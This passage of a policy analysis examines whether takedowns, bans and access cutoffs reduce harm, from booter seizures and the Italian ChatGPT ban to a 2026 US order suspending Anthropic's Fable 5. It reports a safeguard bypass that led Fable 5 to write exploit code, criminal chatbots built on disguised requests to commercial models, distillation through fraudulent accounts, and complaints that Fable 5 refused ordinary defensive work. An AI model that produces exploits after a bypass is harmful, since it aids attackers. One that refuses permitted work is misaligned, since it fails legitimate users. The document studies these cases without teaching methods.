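| Traffic to the servers that relay attacks | Not measured | Fell by 60–95% for two types of server and by over 20% for a third |
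| Attacks on victims | 32% fewer than expected, for at least ten weeks | No significant change in traffic or in the number of victims |

Some of the traffic to relaying servers comes from booters and others searching for servers they can use. Closing a booter may immediately stop its searches without reducing the attacks that other booters launch. Kopp and colleagues conclude that seizing booter websites did not help victims, because the relaying servers stayed online for anyone to use.

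The two teams also counted different attacks. Kopp and colleagues counted only targets that received more than one gigabit per second from more than ten servers, to avoid mistaking ordinary traffic for an attack. This excluded 78% of the possible victims. The decoys also count small attacks, including those on players' home connections. Both results could be right if the seizures mostly stopped small attacks.

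Collier and colleagues suggest that Kopp and colleagues saw less change because they did not adjust for the season, as attacks often rise during school holidays. But Netscout's records usually show attacks falling at the end of the year. If that pattern held, ignoring it would have made the takedown look more effective.

Collier and colleagues' own model provides a better explanation. In it, attacks ran 40% below the prediction for about eight weeks from late October 2018, and this slump ended almost exactly when the FBI acted. Kopp and colleagues' "before" period falls inside the slump. A change from 40% below the prediction to 32% below it would not look like a fall in a month-to-month comparison.

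The slump also casts some doubt on the 32% figure, because if it would have continued anyway, the FBI's action achieved less than the model's estimate. Collier and colleagues linked the slump to the sentencing on 26 October of a man who had used Mirai, a network of hijacked devices, to attack a university. He received six months of home confinement and community service, and was ordered to pay $8.6 million. It is hard to believe that one man's sentence reduced attacks more than the seizure of 15 addresses did. Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2021) later suspected another cause, such as big booters temporarily closing for unrelated reasons, in *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing*, a study based partly on interviews with police and booter operators. The original team had searched the data for unusual dips and then matched them to known events. With more than a dozen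 events to choose from, some matches could be coincidences.

Differences between countries make it less likely that the fall in attacks was a coincidence. After the FBI's action, attacks fell by 49% on American targets but by a statistically insignificant 1% on French ones. France has a large French-language market for booters that the FBI probably did not reach. A worldwide decline with some other cause might also have reduced attacks on French targets.

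In April 2018, an operation led by the Dutch police closed Webstresser, then the biggest booter. Attacks worldwide fell by 21% for three weeks, but attacks on Dutch addresses rose by 146% for four weeks, probably in retaliation.

### Warning adverts and a ban on a forum

Other measures made booters harder to find or discouraged people from using them, without closing any. On 28 October 2016 the owner of HackForums, a large forum for amateur hackers, removed the section where booters advertised. Collier and colleagues later learned that an FBI agent had phoned him. Attacks fell by 30% worldwide for 13 weeks and by 48% in Britain for 15 weeks. A replacement forum attracted almost 800 members before it closed in 2018, and later attempts to start another failed.

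Arrests, as well as the ban, could have reduced attacks that autumn. Israeli police had arrested the alleged operators of vDOS, a leading booter, in September, and police in the United States and the Netherlands arrested two men over another booter in early October. This makes it hard to separate the effect of losing the forum from the effect of losing suppliers.

After the ban, sellers scattered to small channels on Telegram and Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. Each channel usually serves a single booter, so customers can no longer compare sellers in one place. Observers also have more places to watch, but the channels are public, and Collier and colleagues collected about 1.8 million messages from 236 of them.

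From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts that appeared when people in the country searched for booters. The adverts warned young users that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds.

Collier and colleagues compared attacks on Britain with attacks on the United States, where Google did not show the adverts. Victims' locations are a reasonable guide to attackers' locations because games usually match players from the same country. With both series set to 100 in June 2016, the growth trend for attacks on Britain fell from 3.2 to −0.1 during the campaign, while the trend for the United States rose from 5.3 to 6.8. Attacks on Britain jumped in August and then started growing again.

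The adverts probably discouraged newcomers, since existing customers had no need to search for a booter. This would explain why attacks levelled off instead of falling. The comparison is stronger than a before-and-after one, but it covers only two countries, and British police also took other action against booter users in those months. According to Vu and colleagues, similar adverts elsewhere in Europe had mixed, short-term effects.

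Arrests seem to have had less effect. Of the 45 arrests Collier and colleagues identified in their later study, 38 belonged to campaigns with no significant effect on the number of attacks. Booter operators told the researchers that they expected police to ignore suspects in other countries, and that anyone who got caught must have made a mistake.

### Cutting off PayPal

Most booters took payment through PayPal until researchers began reporting their accounts in the summer of 2014. *Stress Testing the Booters* (Karami, Park and McCoy, 2015) followed 23 booters before and after PayPal started freezing the reported accounts. The share able to take PayPal dropped from 70–80% to about half within two days and eventually to 10–30%. PayPal accounts lasted about eight days on average before the campaign and three days during it. Seven of the booters shut down, and most of the others turned to alternatives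 such as Bitcoin. Vu and colleagues date the campaign to 2017, the year a study of its effects on vDOS appeared.

Only 11% of vDOS customers who had paid by PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to a study that Collier and colleagues cite. The rest may have given up, or they may have found a booter whose PayPal account still worked. PYMNTS, a payments news site, reported that vDOS's income fell from more than $42,000 a month to just over $20,000. The booter remained profitable, earning about $597,000 in two years, as Brunt, Pandey and McCoy calculated in *Booted* from its leaked database.

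KrebsOnSecurity (2015), the site of security journalist Brian Krebs, reported a comparison of three booters whose records had leaked. At the one that took only Bitcoin, 2% of people who registered became paying customers, compared with 15% and 23% at the two that took PayPal. The Bitcoin-only booter belonged to a gang that had just become famous for taking down the Xbox and PlayStation networks, so many people may have registered out of curiosity.

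Payment companies can therefore deter casual users even when the sellers stay in business. PayPal's campaign worked only while researchers kept finding new accounts to report, and it left the remaining booters with cryptocurrency, which no company can freeze. Cryptocurrency was the usual way to pay by the time of the 2022 seizures.

### Prices, trust and skill

The economic model of illegal goods predicts that booter prices would rise if enforcement made the services much riskier to run. Karami and colleagues bought the cheapest monthly subscription from 15 booters in 2014 and 2015, at a median price of $10. Four popular booters charged between $8 and $20 for a basic plan in 2018, and Vu and colleagues put the cost of an unlimited monthly plan at about $20 in 2025. The plans are not identical, but prices show no sign of a large increase after a decade of arrests and seizures. One reason is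 that booters cost little to run and many small ones rent attack capacity from bigger ones, so a newcomer needs little money to start.

Trust in booters suffered more, because customers usually pay in advance and lose their money when a booter disappears. After the 2018 seizures, some operators who knew how to run the servers quit, and the booters that depended on them could no longer launch attacks. Customers accused those booters of fraud. Quality was unreliable even without police action. Kopp and colleagues paid about $179 for one booter's premium plan and received roughly a quarter of the advertised attack strength.

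The National Crime Agency deliberately increased this distrust by setting up fake booters before the December 2022 seizures. People who registered saw a warning instead of an attack service, and officers visited a few of them at home. The sites had about 7,000 visits in two months, and interest faded after about a week, but they gave customers a reason to suspect every new booter. On HackForums, members began warning each other about police traps, whereas five years earlier they had mostly talked about how little the British police could do.

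Messages in the seized booters' Telegram channels fell from about 1,000 to 300 a week over two months. The day after the seizures, one operator told customers that the business was risky and would not last. Others offered their code for sale or looked for freelance work. These statements come from a few people, but 23 booters stayed closed.

There is less evidence that the skill customers need has changed. In 2023 they could still order an attack from a web page, and most didn't hide their IP address. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, the researchers' own summary, argues that it would be a win if booters became niche services for committed criminals instead of easy tools for teenagers. This shift would make the remaining trade harder to see and its customers more dangerous on average, as opponents of restrictions predict, but it would spare most of the people whom booters now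 knock offline.

### Takedowns of malware

Malware is harder to study this way because no network of decoys counts infections by all malware. Vu and colleagues mention several takedowns with limited results. LockBit, a group that encrypts victims' files and demands a ransom, reappeared a week after an international police operation against it in 2024. Millions of computers still carried the Conficker worm years after defenders took control of its network, though its makers could no longer use them.

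In May 2025 Microsoft and several governments acted against Lumma, a program that steals saved passwords and payment details and that its makers rented to other criminals by the month. The operation seized about 2,300 of Lumma's web addresses. Microsoft said it had found 394,000 infected Windows computers in the previous two months. The security company Trend Micro reported that attacks on its own customers had returned to their usual level by July. Lumma's activity declined again that autumn, after someone published what they said were the personal details of its main developers, and Trend Micro saw criminals moving to rival programs. If that account is right, exposing the people hurt Lumma more than seizing its addresses did, but Lumma's customers still had other suppliers.

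Cobalt Strike has far more lawful users than booters or Lumma do. Security firms use it, with a client's permission, to imitate an intruder and see whether the client's staff notice. Its American owner, Fortra, screens buyers, but criminals use unlicensed copies of older versions. In 2023 a US court allowed Microsoft, Fortra and a health-sector security group to cut off web addresses connected to those copies. Europol, the European Union's police agency, announced that police reported 690 internet addresses to hosting companies during one week in June 2024, and that the companies took down 593.

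Fortra said in March 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike it could see had fallen by 80% in two years. Fortra sells Cobalt Strike and has an interest in showing that criminals no longer favour it. The count would also miss intruders who had hidden their copies better. According to Microsoft, some intruders had begun switching to free alternatives by 2022, so fewer copies of Cobalt Strike need not mean fewer break-ins. But licensed testers kept the tool throughout, much as the administrators in the Keyring example kept theirs under the licence rule.

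## Access bans on AI models: Italy, unsupported countries and the June 2026 order

Licensed testers could keep Cobalt Strike because they had their own copies, but customers of a hosted AI model lose it when the provider cuts them off. Cutting off access should therefore be one of the most effective ways to restrict software, though in practice its effect has depended a lot on whether the model stayed available to others. In 2023 Italy blocked ChatGPT within its borders, and OpenAI does not offer it in China, Russia, Iran and some other countries. In both cases the service still worked elsewhere, and some people in the restricted countries found a way in. In June 2026, after an order from the US government, Anthropic switched off two models worldwide, so there was no service elsewhere for users to reach.

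### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, arguing that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting large amounts of personal data to train its models. The service returned to Italy on 28 April, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns.

David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, economists at Monash University in Australia, used the ban to measure how much programmers depended on ChatGPT. GitHub records the time of every public action on a coding project, so they could compare Italians with programmers in nearby countries day by day. Their method, called difference in differences, is a subtraction:

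effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before)

If output falls by 5% in Italy and by 3% in the other countries because Easter is coming, the method attributes only two of the five percentage points to the ban.

They have published two versions of the study, with very different results.

| | April 2023 version | June 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Users | About 8,200 | More than 36,000 |
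| Comparison countries | Austria and France | Austria, France and Spain |
| Working days compared | Two before and two after, for the main result | Four before and four after |
| Main measure | Whether a user published a release that day | Whether a user did any productive work that day |
| Result | About 50% fewer releases for two days, then recovery | No significant change overall |

The 50% fall in software releases reported in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) is much weaker evidence than it sounds. A release is a packaged version of a program, ready for others to install. The fall appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile, and these users published a release on only 2.4% of days. The estimated fall was 1.2 percentage points, with a margin of error from about 0.2 to 2.2 points, so the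 true fall could have been anywhere from a tenth to nine-tenths. The sample had about 960 such Italians, so roughly a dozen fewer than expected published a release each day. Their total activity and two broader measures of output did not change significantly.

The second version of the paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), replaced the first. Among users who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later (treated as less experienced), the chance of doing any productive work on a given day rose by 1.9 percentage points from a base of 23.4%. Project owners also accepted more of the changes these users proposed. Users who had joined earlier produced about as much as before but closed fewer issues (bug reports or requests for changes). Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT had been giving beginners wrong answers that took time to fix, but say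 it may only have been distracting them.

A third study of the Italian ban, *Beyond Code* (2025), put the immediate loss of productivity among programmers at 8.7%. Since the three estimates range from a halving to no change, the loss was probably small. Programmers also had substitutes that kept working throughout the ban: GitHub's coding assistant, which ran on OpenAI's technology, and the newly launched rivals Claude and Bard.

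The Italian results are a poor guide to how much a ban would disrupt programmers' work now. ChatGPT was four months old when Italy blocked it, and anyone using it for code had to copy text in and out of a web page. Many companies have since built AI models into their own software, so a block would interrupt work that no individual employee had chosen to hand to a model. There are also many more substitutes now, including open-weight models that no authority can switch off.

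### Searching for a way round the block

Output is only an indirect sign of whether Italians stopped using ChatGPT, so Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked at interest in tools for bypassing internet restrictions. They used synthetic control, the method Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro applied to deepfake forums, to build a counterfactual Italy from other European Union countries.

On Monday 3 April, the first working day of the ban, Google searches about VPNs were 52 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, than the level estimated without the ban. They averaged 21 points higher over the week. The number of people using Tor's harder-to-block entry points rose by about 9%, while ordinary Tor use hardly changed.

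The searches show that many Italians wanted a way round the ban, but not how many found one. Google reports search volume relative to the busiest day in the period, not as a number of people, and some people may have searched only because they were curious about the news. The extra searches faded within about three days. Kreitmeir and Raschky take this to mean that people had found what they were looking for, but searches would also have faded if people had given up. The Tor figures measure actual use, but so few people use Tor that a 9% increase cannot account for many of ChatGPT's Italian users. Daily figures for VPN use would settle the question, but the economists could not get them.

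Circumvention also makes the measured effect of a ban smaller. Suppose half of the Italian programmers who used ChatGPT kept their access. The 8.7% fall would then be an average over people who lost the tool and people who didn't, and the fall among those who lost it would be about 17%. A small effect on output can therefore mean either that the tool mattered little or that many people got around the ban.

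### Scientists in countries where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT

The Italian ban ended too soon to show how people respond to a lasting restriction, so China is a better case. OpenAI required an internet address and a phone number from a supported country to open an account, and the Chinese government also restricts the service.

Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, looked for traces of ChatGPT in scientific writing because they could not see who had an account. Early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve" and "intricate". They took thousands of abstracts written before ChatGPT existed, had ChatGPT polish each one, and trained a program to tell the two versions apart. The program did better than two commercial detectors, including on papers whose authors had declared their use of AI. They then ran it on about 340,000 preprints (papers posted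 online before a journal accepts them) from biology, medicine, computing, physics and related fields.

By August 2023 the program flagged 22.3% of preprints from China and 11.1% of those from countries where ChatGPT was legally available. Chinese scientists had no widely available domestic alternative then, because Baidu did not open its chatbot, the first major legal one, to the general public until the end of that month. Bao and colleagues conclude that the restriction was ineffective in science.

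Scientists in other countries might have been using a different model, so the researchers ran a separate test on what they call the clean period, from ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 to 5 February 2023, when it had no major public rival.

| Preprints | Gap in the clean period | Gap in the full period, to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and medicine | 0.0 points | +7.9 points |
| Computing, physics, mathematics and related fields | −2.1 points | +2.2 points |

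A positive gap means more signs of ChatGPT where OpenAI did not offer it. Neither gap in the clean period is statistically significant, and Bao and colleagues take this as evidence against a large effect. But the test was unlikely to detect one, because almost nobody was using ChatGPT to write abstracts yet and a restriction had very little use to reduce. In countries with access, the program flagged about 2.6% of papers outside computational fields in the clean period, but it also flagged about 2% of biology and medicine papers written before ChatGPT existed. In the other fields, the program's error rate before ChatGPT was 1.7 points higher for countries with access, which by itself would explain most of the −2.1 gap.

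The results for the full period are stronger, but they don't show how much Chinese scientists would have used ChatGPT without the restriction. Scientists who have to publish in a foreign language gain more from a tool that polishes English than native speakers do, so Chinese use might have been even higher with free access. Bao and colleagues tested this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and use was again higher where ChatGPT was unavailable, by 2.2 points. This only partly solves the problem, because more than 80% of the preprints from countries without access came from China, so the comparison is largely between China and a few neighbours. If 30% of Chinese preprints would have shown signs of ChatGPT under free access, the restriction stopped about a quarter of the use, and the published figures would be the same.

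The method also misclassifies some scientists. A scientist in Germany who used ChatGPT to write code but not abstracts would count as a non-user. A Chinese scientist whose editor in another country ran the text through ChatGPT would count as a user. Bao and colleagues note that scientists may be better than other workers at getting around a ban, or more motivated to try. Scientists' careers depend on publishing in English, so their behavior is weak evidence about casual users.

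In July 2024, after the last preprints in the study, OpenAI tightened the restriction by blocking more API traffic from unsupported countries. The restriction now matters less, though, because scientists in China can use Chinese models for tasks such as polishing an abstract. In June 2026 the four most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers send requests to many companies' models, were usually all Chinese.

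### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. It identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

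On Friday evening the US government ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. An American official confirmed to Bloomberg that the letter came from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models and required a licence before any foreign person could have access, according to 赵's *当Fable 5全球下架，GLM 5.2逼近Opus 4.8“意义重大*, a Chinese article that relies on Bloomberg's reporting.

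The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, as Anthropic explained that night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later said that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A payment card or an internet address can suggest where customers are, but not their nationality. Because the order took effect immediately, Anthropic cut off access for everyone.

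The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the June 2026 order the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. It warned that the duty could extend to people who use the model indirectly. For example, a foreign employee using a company sales tool built on Fable 5 would count as a foreign national using the model. The State Department's 1994 advice on encryption downloads relied on a notice that foreigners could ignore, whereas compliance with the 2026 order cut off all Americans as well.

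The order succeeded in cutting off access, but it is less clear that it denied anyone a dangerous ability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws as Fable 5 had in Amazon's report. Every model the company tried, including its small and cheap Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also described the abilities in Amazon's report as, by all accounts, not cutting-edge. The government feared that a worse bypass would follow and give users access to the abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic calls better than nearly all human experts at finding and exploiting flaws. A test of the bypass that Amazon had already found cannot show whether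 that fear was justified.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these were more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back to users worldwide on 1 July, nearly three weeks after it went offline.

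Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and stops those it judges dangerous. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When it flags a request, Fable 5 tells the user and hands the request to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Harmful requests are rare, so even a small error rate affects mostly lawful users. Suppose 100 out of a million coding requests use the technique, and the classifier stops 99 of them but also flags one in 200 of the rest. About 5,000 harmless requests would then go to Opus 4.8, along with the 99 harmful ones. CyberScoop noted that security professionals were complaining even before the order that Fable 5 refused ordinary defensive work.

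### Where Fable 5's users went

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the order came, so there is no normal level of use to compare with what came after, and where its customers went can only be inferred from other models' traffic. OpenRouter publishes how many tokens (short chunks of text) each model handles, and the Chinese newspaper *National Business Daily* adds up the weekly totals for the models at the top of OpenRouter's list. *中国AI大模型调用量连续6周领跑！全球前5中占4席，DeepSeek稳居第1；Claude跌出前5* (宋, 2026) covers the week before the order, and *18.42万亿Token，中国AI大模型周调用量连续七周领跑* (每日经济新闻, 2026) covers the week that ended two days after it. *18.81万亿Token！中国大模型周调用量连续八周领跑* (宋, 2026) and *中国AI大模型调用量连续九周领跑，美国份额一年内从72%跌至33%* (宋, 2026) cover the two full weeks without Fable 5.

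| Week in June 2026 | All models (trillion tokens) | Listed Chinese models | Listed American models | Chinese share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 36.1 | 14.2 | 3.2 | 39% |
| 8–14 (order on the 12th) | 44.6 | 18.4 | 5.7 | 41% |
| 15–21 | 46.7 | 18.8 | 5.8 | 40% |
| 22–28 | 46.7 | 20.4 | 4.3 | 44% |

Fable 5's users do not seem to have rushed to Chinese models in the week of 15–21 June. Traffic to Chinese models grew by 2% that week, after 30% the week before, and its share of the total slipped slightly. Traffic to American models held steady. The model that gained noticeably was Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which the order did not cover. Its traffic rose by 36%, after 8% the week before. Opus 4.8 was only a few weeks old and might have grown anyway, but it was the obvious replacement for anyone with an Anthropic account who had just lost access to the better model.

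The fall of 1.5 trillion tokens in American traffic the following week is probably an effect of how the newspaper counts. It includes only the top nine or so models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped off the list that week. Sonnet had ranked just below Opus 4.8, which handled 1.7 trillion tokens, so its absence from the list could account for the whole fall even if its users sent nearly as many requests as before. About half of OpenRouter's traffic goes to models outside the list.

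OpenRouter is also a poor sample of Anthropic's customers. Most people use Claude through Anthropic's own apps or a big cloud company, so OpenRouter's data doesn't show whether they switch to another model. OpenRouter's users are developers who want to switch between models easily, often to find the cheapest one for a simple job. Token counts overstate the importance of such jobs, since a cheap model reading a million receipts uses more tokens than an expensive one solving a hard problem.

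OpenRouter promoted a combination of several models working together as a stand-in for Fable 5, according to 高 (2026) in *Fable 5 刚被封杀，OpenRouter 用「多模型协作」搞出了「平替天团」*.

### Whether GLM-5.2 was the market's reply

On 13 June the Beijing company Zhipu (Z.ai) launched GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face's staff later used to analyse the break-in at their company. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, call the launch "the market's reply" to the American order. They add that an open model from Rio de Janeiro's city government and a new model from the Japanese company Sakana followed, and that "none of this was coincidence".

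The order cannot have prompted Zhipu to build GLM-5.2, because designing, training and testing a model with 753 billion parameters takes months. 新智元's *Fable 5突遭下架，GLM-5.2全量开放* (2026), published the morning after the launch, mentions that Zhipu had begun testing the model with some subscribers a couple of days earlier. That was probably before the order, which reached Anthropic early on the morning of 13 June, Beijing time. GLM-5.2 also followed GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 in the same series.

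When the model launched on 13 June, only subscribers to Zhipu's coding service could use it. The company promised to release the weights the following week, and anyone could download them from 17 June, five days after the order.

The order may still have affected the launch date, the publicity or the number of people who tried the model. Zhipu could have brought the launch forward by a few days, but there is no evidence that it did. The publicity is easier to document. *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) reports that Zhipu's founder called the American restrictions "deeply regrettable" and stressed that his own model was fully open. Sakana advertised its model as free of the risk of export controls. Zhipu's shares also rose, but this shows only that investors expected the company to gain customers.

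The American order seems to have had a modest effect on uptake. GLM-5.2 handled 2.1 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week of 22–28 June, up 66% from about 1.3 trillion the week before. But new models often grow quickly. MiniMax M3, another Chinese model, came out at the start of June, before the order, and grew by 73% between the first and second weeks of the month, from 2.5 trillion tokens to 4.3 trillion. Only two days of that second week came after the order. Some GLM-5.2 users will have gone straight to Zhipu or run the weights themselves, so its total use is higher than the OpenRouter figure.

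GLM-5.2 was also closer to a substitute for Opus 4.8 than for Fable 5, so it would not have helped someone who needed more than Opus 4.8 could do. 赵 gives its score on one test of long programming tasks as 74.4, against 75.1 for Opus 4.8, but on the hardest test it scored 13 to Opus 4.8's 26.

Graylin and Rosenwasser worry more about trust, because a government that can remove a model overnight gives every foreign customer a reason to depend on someone else. That is plausible, and the effect would take longer than three weeks to appear. In late November, Chinese models led OpenRouter for the thirtieth week in a row, with about 53% of all tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. But that run began around the start of May, six weeks before the order. 宋 cites a report that the share of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in OpenRouter's traffic had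 fallen from 72% to 33% in the year to June. Low prices explain much of this trend, and the totals don't show how much the order contributed.

OpenRouter could separate them. The order targeted foreigners, so Americans had much less reason to fear a repeat. If the order damaged trust, foreign developers should have moved away from American models faster than American developers did after June. The subtraction that Kreitmeir and Raschky used on Italy would measure the difference.

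### Resold access and copied models

Bao and colleagues did not observe how scientists in China reached ChatGPT, but they point to public signs of a trade in access soon after its launch. People bought and sold approved accounts, and intermediaries passed on other people's requests. The trade is not hard to find, but the provider cannot easily see who is using it, because one account may serve hundreds of people in a country where the provider has no customers.

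Buyers don't always get the model they pay for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 unofficial services of this kind, which academics had used in 187 papers. The researchers tested three of them against the official versions. Results differed by as much as 47% on some tasks, and about 46% of identity checks failed to confirm that the model was the one advertised. Some of the apparent use of restricted models is therefore use of other models.

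Resold access matters more when the buyer wants to copy the model. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model huge numbers of questions and trains a weaker one on the answers. Anthropic, which does not sell its models in China, said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, more than 13 million of them by MiniMax. Anthropic competes with all three companies, and its count covers only the accounts it detected.

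The number of exchanges does not show how much the copying improved the companies' models, which also depend on the companies' own research and computing power. If the copying helped much, it has lasting effects, because Anthropic can close a fraudulent account but cannot take back the answers it has already given. Once a developer has trained an open-weight model on those answers, anyone can download the model.

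### Criminal chatbots

Providers also ban individual users, and people who expect a refusal can buy a chatbot advertised as never refusing. The best known, WormGPT, appeared in the summer of 2023 and ran on an older open-weight model. Its maker shut it down within weeks, after press coverage, and other sellers reused the name.

*Malla* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of this market. It examined 212 malicious services and projects and found eight underlying models. Some sellers used open-weight models without safety controls, while others sent disguised requests to commercial models. Many of the products were small apps on ordinary public platforms, where buyers could find them without going to underground markets.

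Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in November 2025 that one of the services, WormGPT 4, cost $50 a month or $220 for lifetime access, and that a rival was free. The team found that both wrote fluent scam messages and simple malicious programs that worked. That is enough to help a beginner, but far below the abilities of Fable 5 that worried the US government.

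Sellers who start from a free open-weight model can charge little because they have no training costs to recover, and a ban on a hosted model does not cut off their supply. Sellers who secretly rely on a commercial model are more vulnerable, because its provider can find and close their accounts, which also cuts off their customers. Like the 1990s surveys of encryption products, lists of criminal chatbots do not show how many customers the products have, or how many of those customers would have used an ordinary chatbot if it had not refused them.

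## What the cases predict for controls on frontier AI models

The earlier cases differ on five conditions that help explain why some restrictions lasted and others did not. The entries for casual users and for harm are rough judgments, because hardly anyone has measured either.

| Case | File or service | Substitute ready? | Casual users | Cost of a replacement | Source of harm | What happened to use |
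|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption exports, 1990s | File | Yes, but seldom inside ordinary programs | Most | Low for skilled programmers | A few users | Determined buyers got strong encryption, ordinary users kept weak |
| Spyware vendors | Service | Yes, rival vendors | Almost none | High | A few governments | Some vendors shrank, others moved; total unknown |
| Tornado Cash | Code without an operator | Yes, other mixers | Many | Low, but a new pool needs depositors | A few big thieves | Fell by about 72% |
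| Gun files | File | Yes, copies everywhere | Most | Almost nothing | A few users | No measurable fall |
| Deepfake forum, 2018 | Forum | No | Most | A site in days, a community in years | Many users | Public posts fell by about 90% |
| Deepfake forum, 2025 | Forum | Yes, larger sites | Most | An afternoon | Many users | No sign of a fall |
| Booters, 2022 | Service | Yes, dozens | Most | Hours | Many users | Attacks fell 20–40%, recovered within six weeks |
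| ChatGPT in Italy and China | Service | Few in early 2023 | Unknown | High, but it still ran elsewhere | Unclear | Small loss in Italy, wide use by Chinese scientists |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Service | Yes, weaker models | Unknown | Very high | A few users, in the government's view | Stopped completely for nearly three weeks |

Whether the software was a file or a service mattered less than one would expect. Nobody could delete Tornado Cash's code, yet its use fell much further than booter attacks did after the FBI seized 48 booters. A booter operator could launch a new site within a day. Restricting a service works best when the service is expensive to replace, as Megaupload was with its 25 petabytes of stored files.

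Displacement occurred in cases where a public substitute was already available when the restriction began. The two deepfake forums come closest to a controlled comparison because they served the same activity and similar users, but only the second forum's members had larger sites to join. However, the comparison overstates the pattern because better AI tools were also increasing the number of fakes in 2025.

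Lasting reductions occurred among casual users who faced the obstacle repeatedly, such as film pirates and Tornado Cash users, whereas someone who wants a gun file has to get past it only once.

The evidence conflicts most where researchers measured different things. Visits to the seized booters stayed low, but attacks recovered. Deposits into Tornado Cash collapsed, but the biggest thieves kept using it. In the encryption debate, the industry counted the products on sale, while officials pointed to how few people used them. Restrictions tend to look useless when judged by the number of available tools and effective when judged by the number of users. For the most dangerous software, the behaviour of a small number of people is what matters, and it is the hardest thing to measure.

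Nine cases are also too few to separate the effects of the conditions, and most of the studies followed users for months, whereas printed guns took years to spread. Any prediction about AI based on these cases is therefore a reasoned guess.

### How far open models trail the frontier

A frontier model is expensive to build and almost free to copy, a combination that none of the older cases had to the same degree. Building a replacement takes months and many scarce chips, but once somebody publishes comparable weights, anyone with the right hardware can download and run them. So how long open-weight models take to catch up matters a good deal for any control on hosted models.

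On 16 October 2026, *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gave the newest estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber abilities. The best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. In July, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had put the cyber gap at four to seven months. On Epoch AI's general index, the gap averaged only four months from January to late May 2026, or 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

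Single benchmark scores make the gap look smaller. *Model Panic*, an article from the free-market think tank R Street, put GLM-5.2 within one percentage point of the leading American models, but on the hardest of the programming tests GLM-5.2 scored only half as high as Opus 4.8. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong analysis, compared public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That would turn a four-month gap into one of nearly eight months. The private benchmarks may overstate the gap, however, because testers often reach Chinese models through other companies' servers, which can make the models perform worse.

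If the cyber gap holds, an open-weight model will match Mythos 5, released on 9 June, around the turn of the year. That would happen without anybody breaking a rule. The gap is therefore the delay a company gets by keeping its own model hosted while others publish theirs. A restriction on publishing would lengthen that delay, but nobody has estimated by how much.

### What seven months buys

AISI describes the gap as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

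Suppose a hosted model finds a flaw in a program that 10,000 hospitals use, and the program's maker releases a patch a month later. One thousand hospitals never install it because they run old machines that nobody maintains. Among the other 9,000, a third of those still exposed install it each month. Eventually an open-weight model appears that lets anyone find the same flaw.

| Open model arrives after | Hospitals still exposed |
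|---|---|
| No delay | 10,000 |
| 4 months | 3,667 |
| 7 months | 1,790 |
| 13 months | 1,069 |

Extending the delay from four months to seven protects nearly 1,900 hospitals, while another six months protects only about 720 more. After seven months, paying someone to replace the old machines would do more good than a longer delay. If only a tenth of the hospitals still exposed installed the repair each month, 5,783 would remain exposed after seven months, and the extra six months would protect about 2,240. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, said that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

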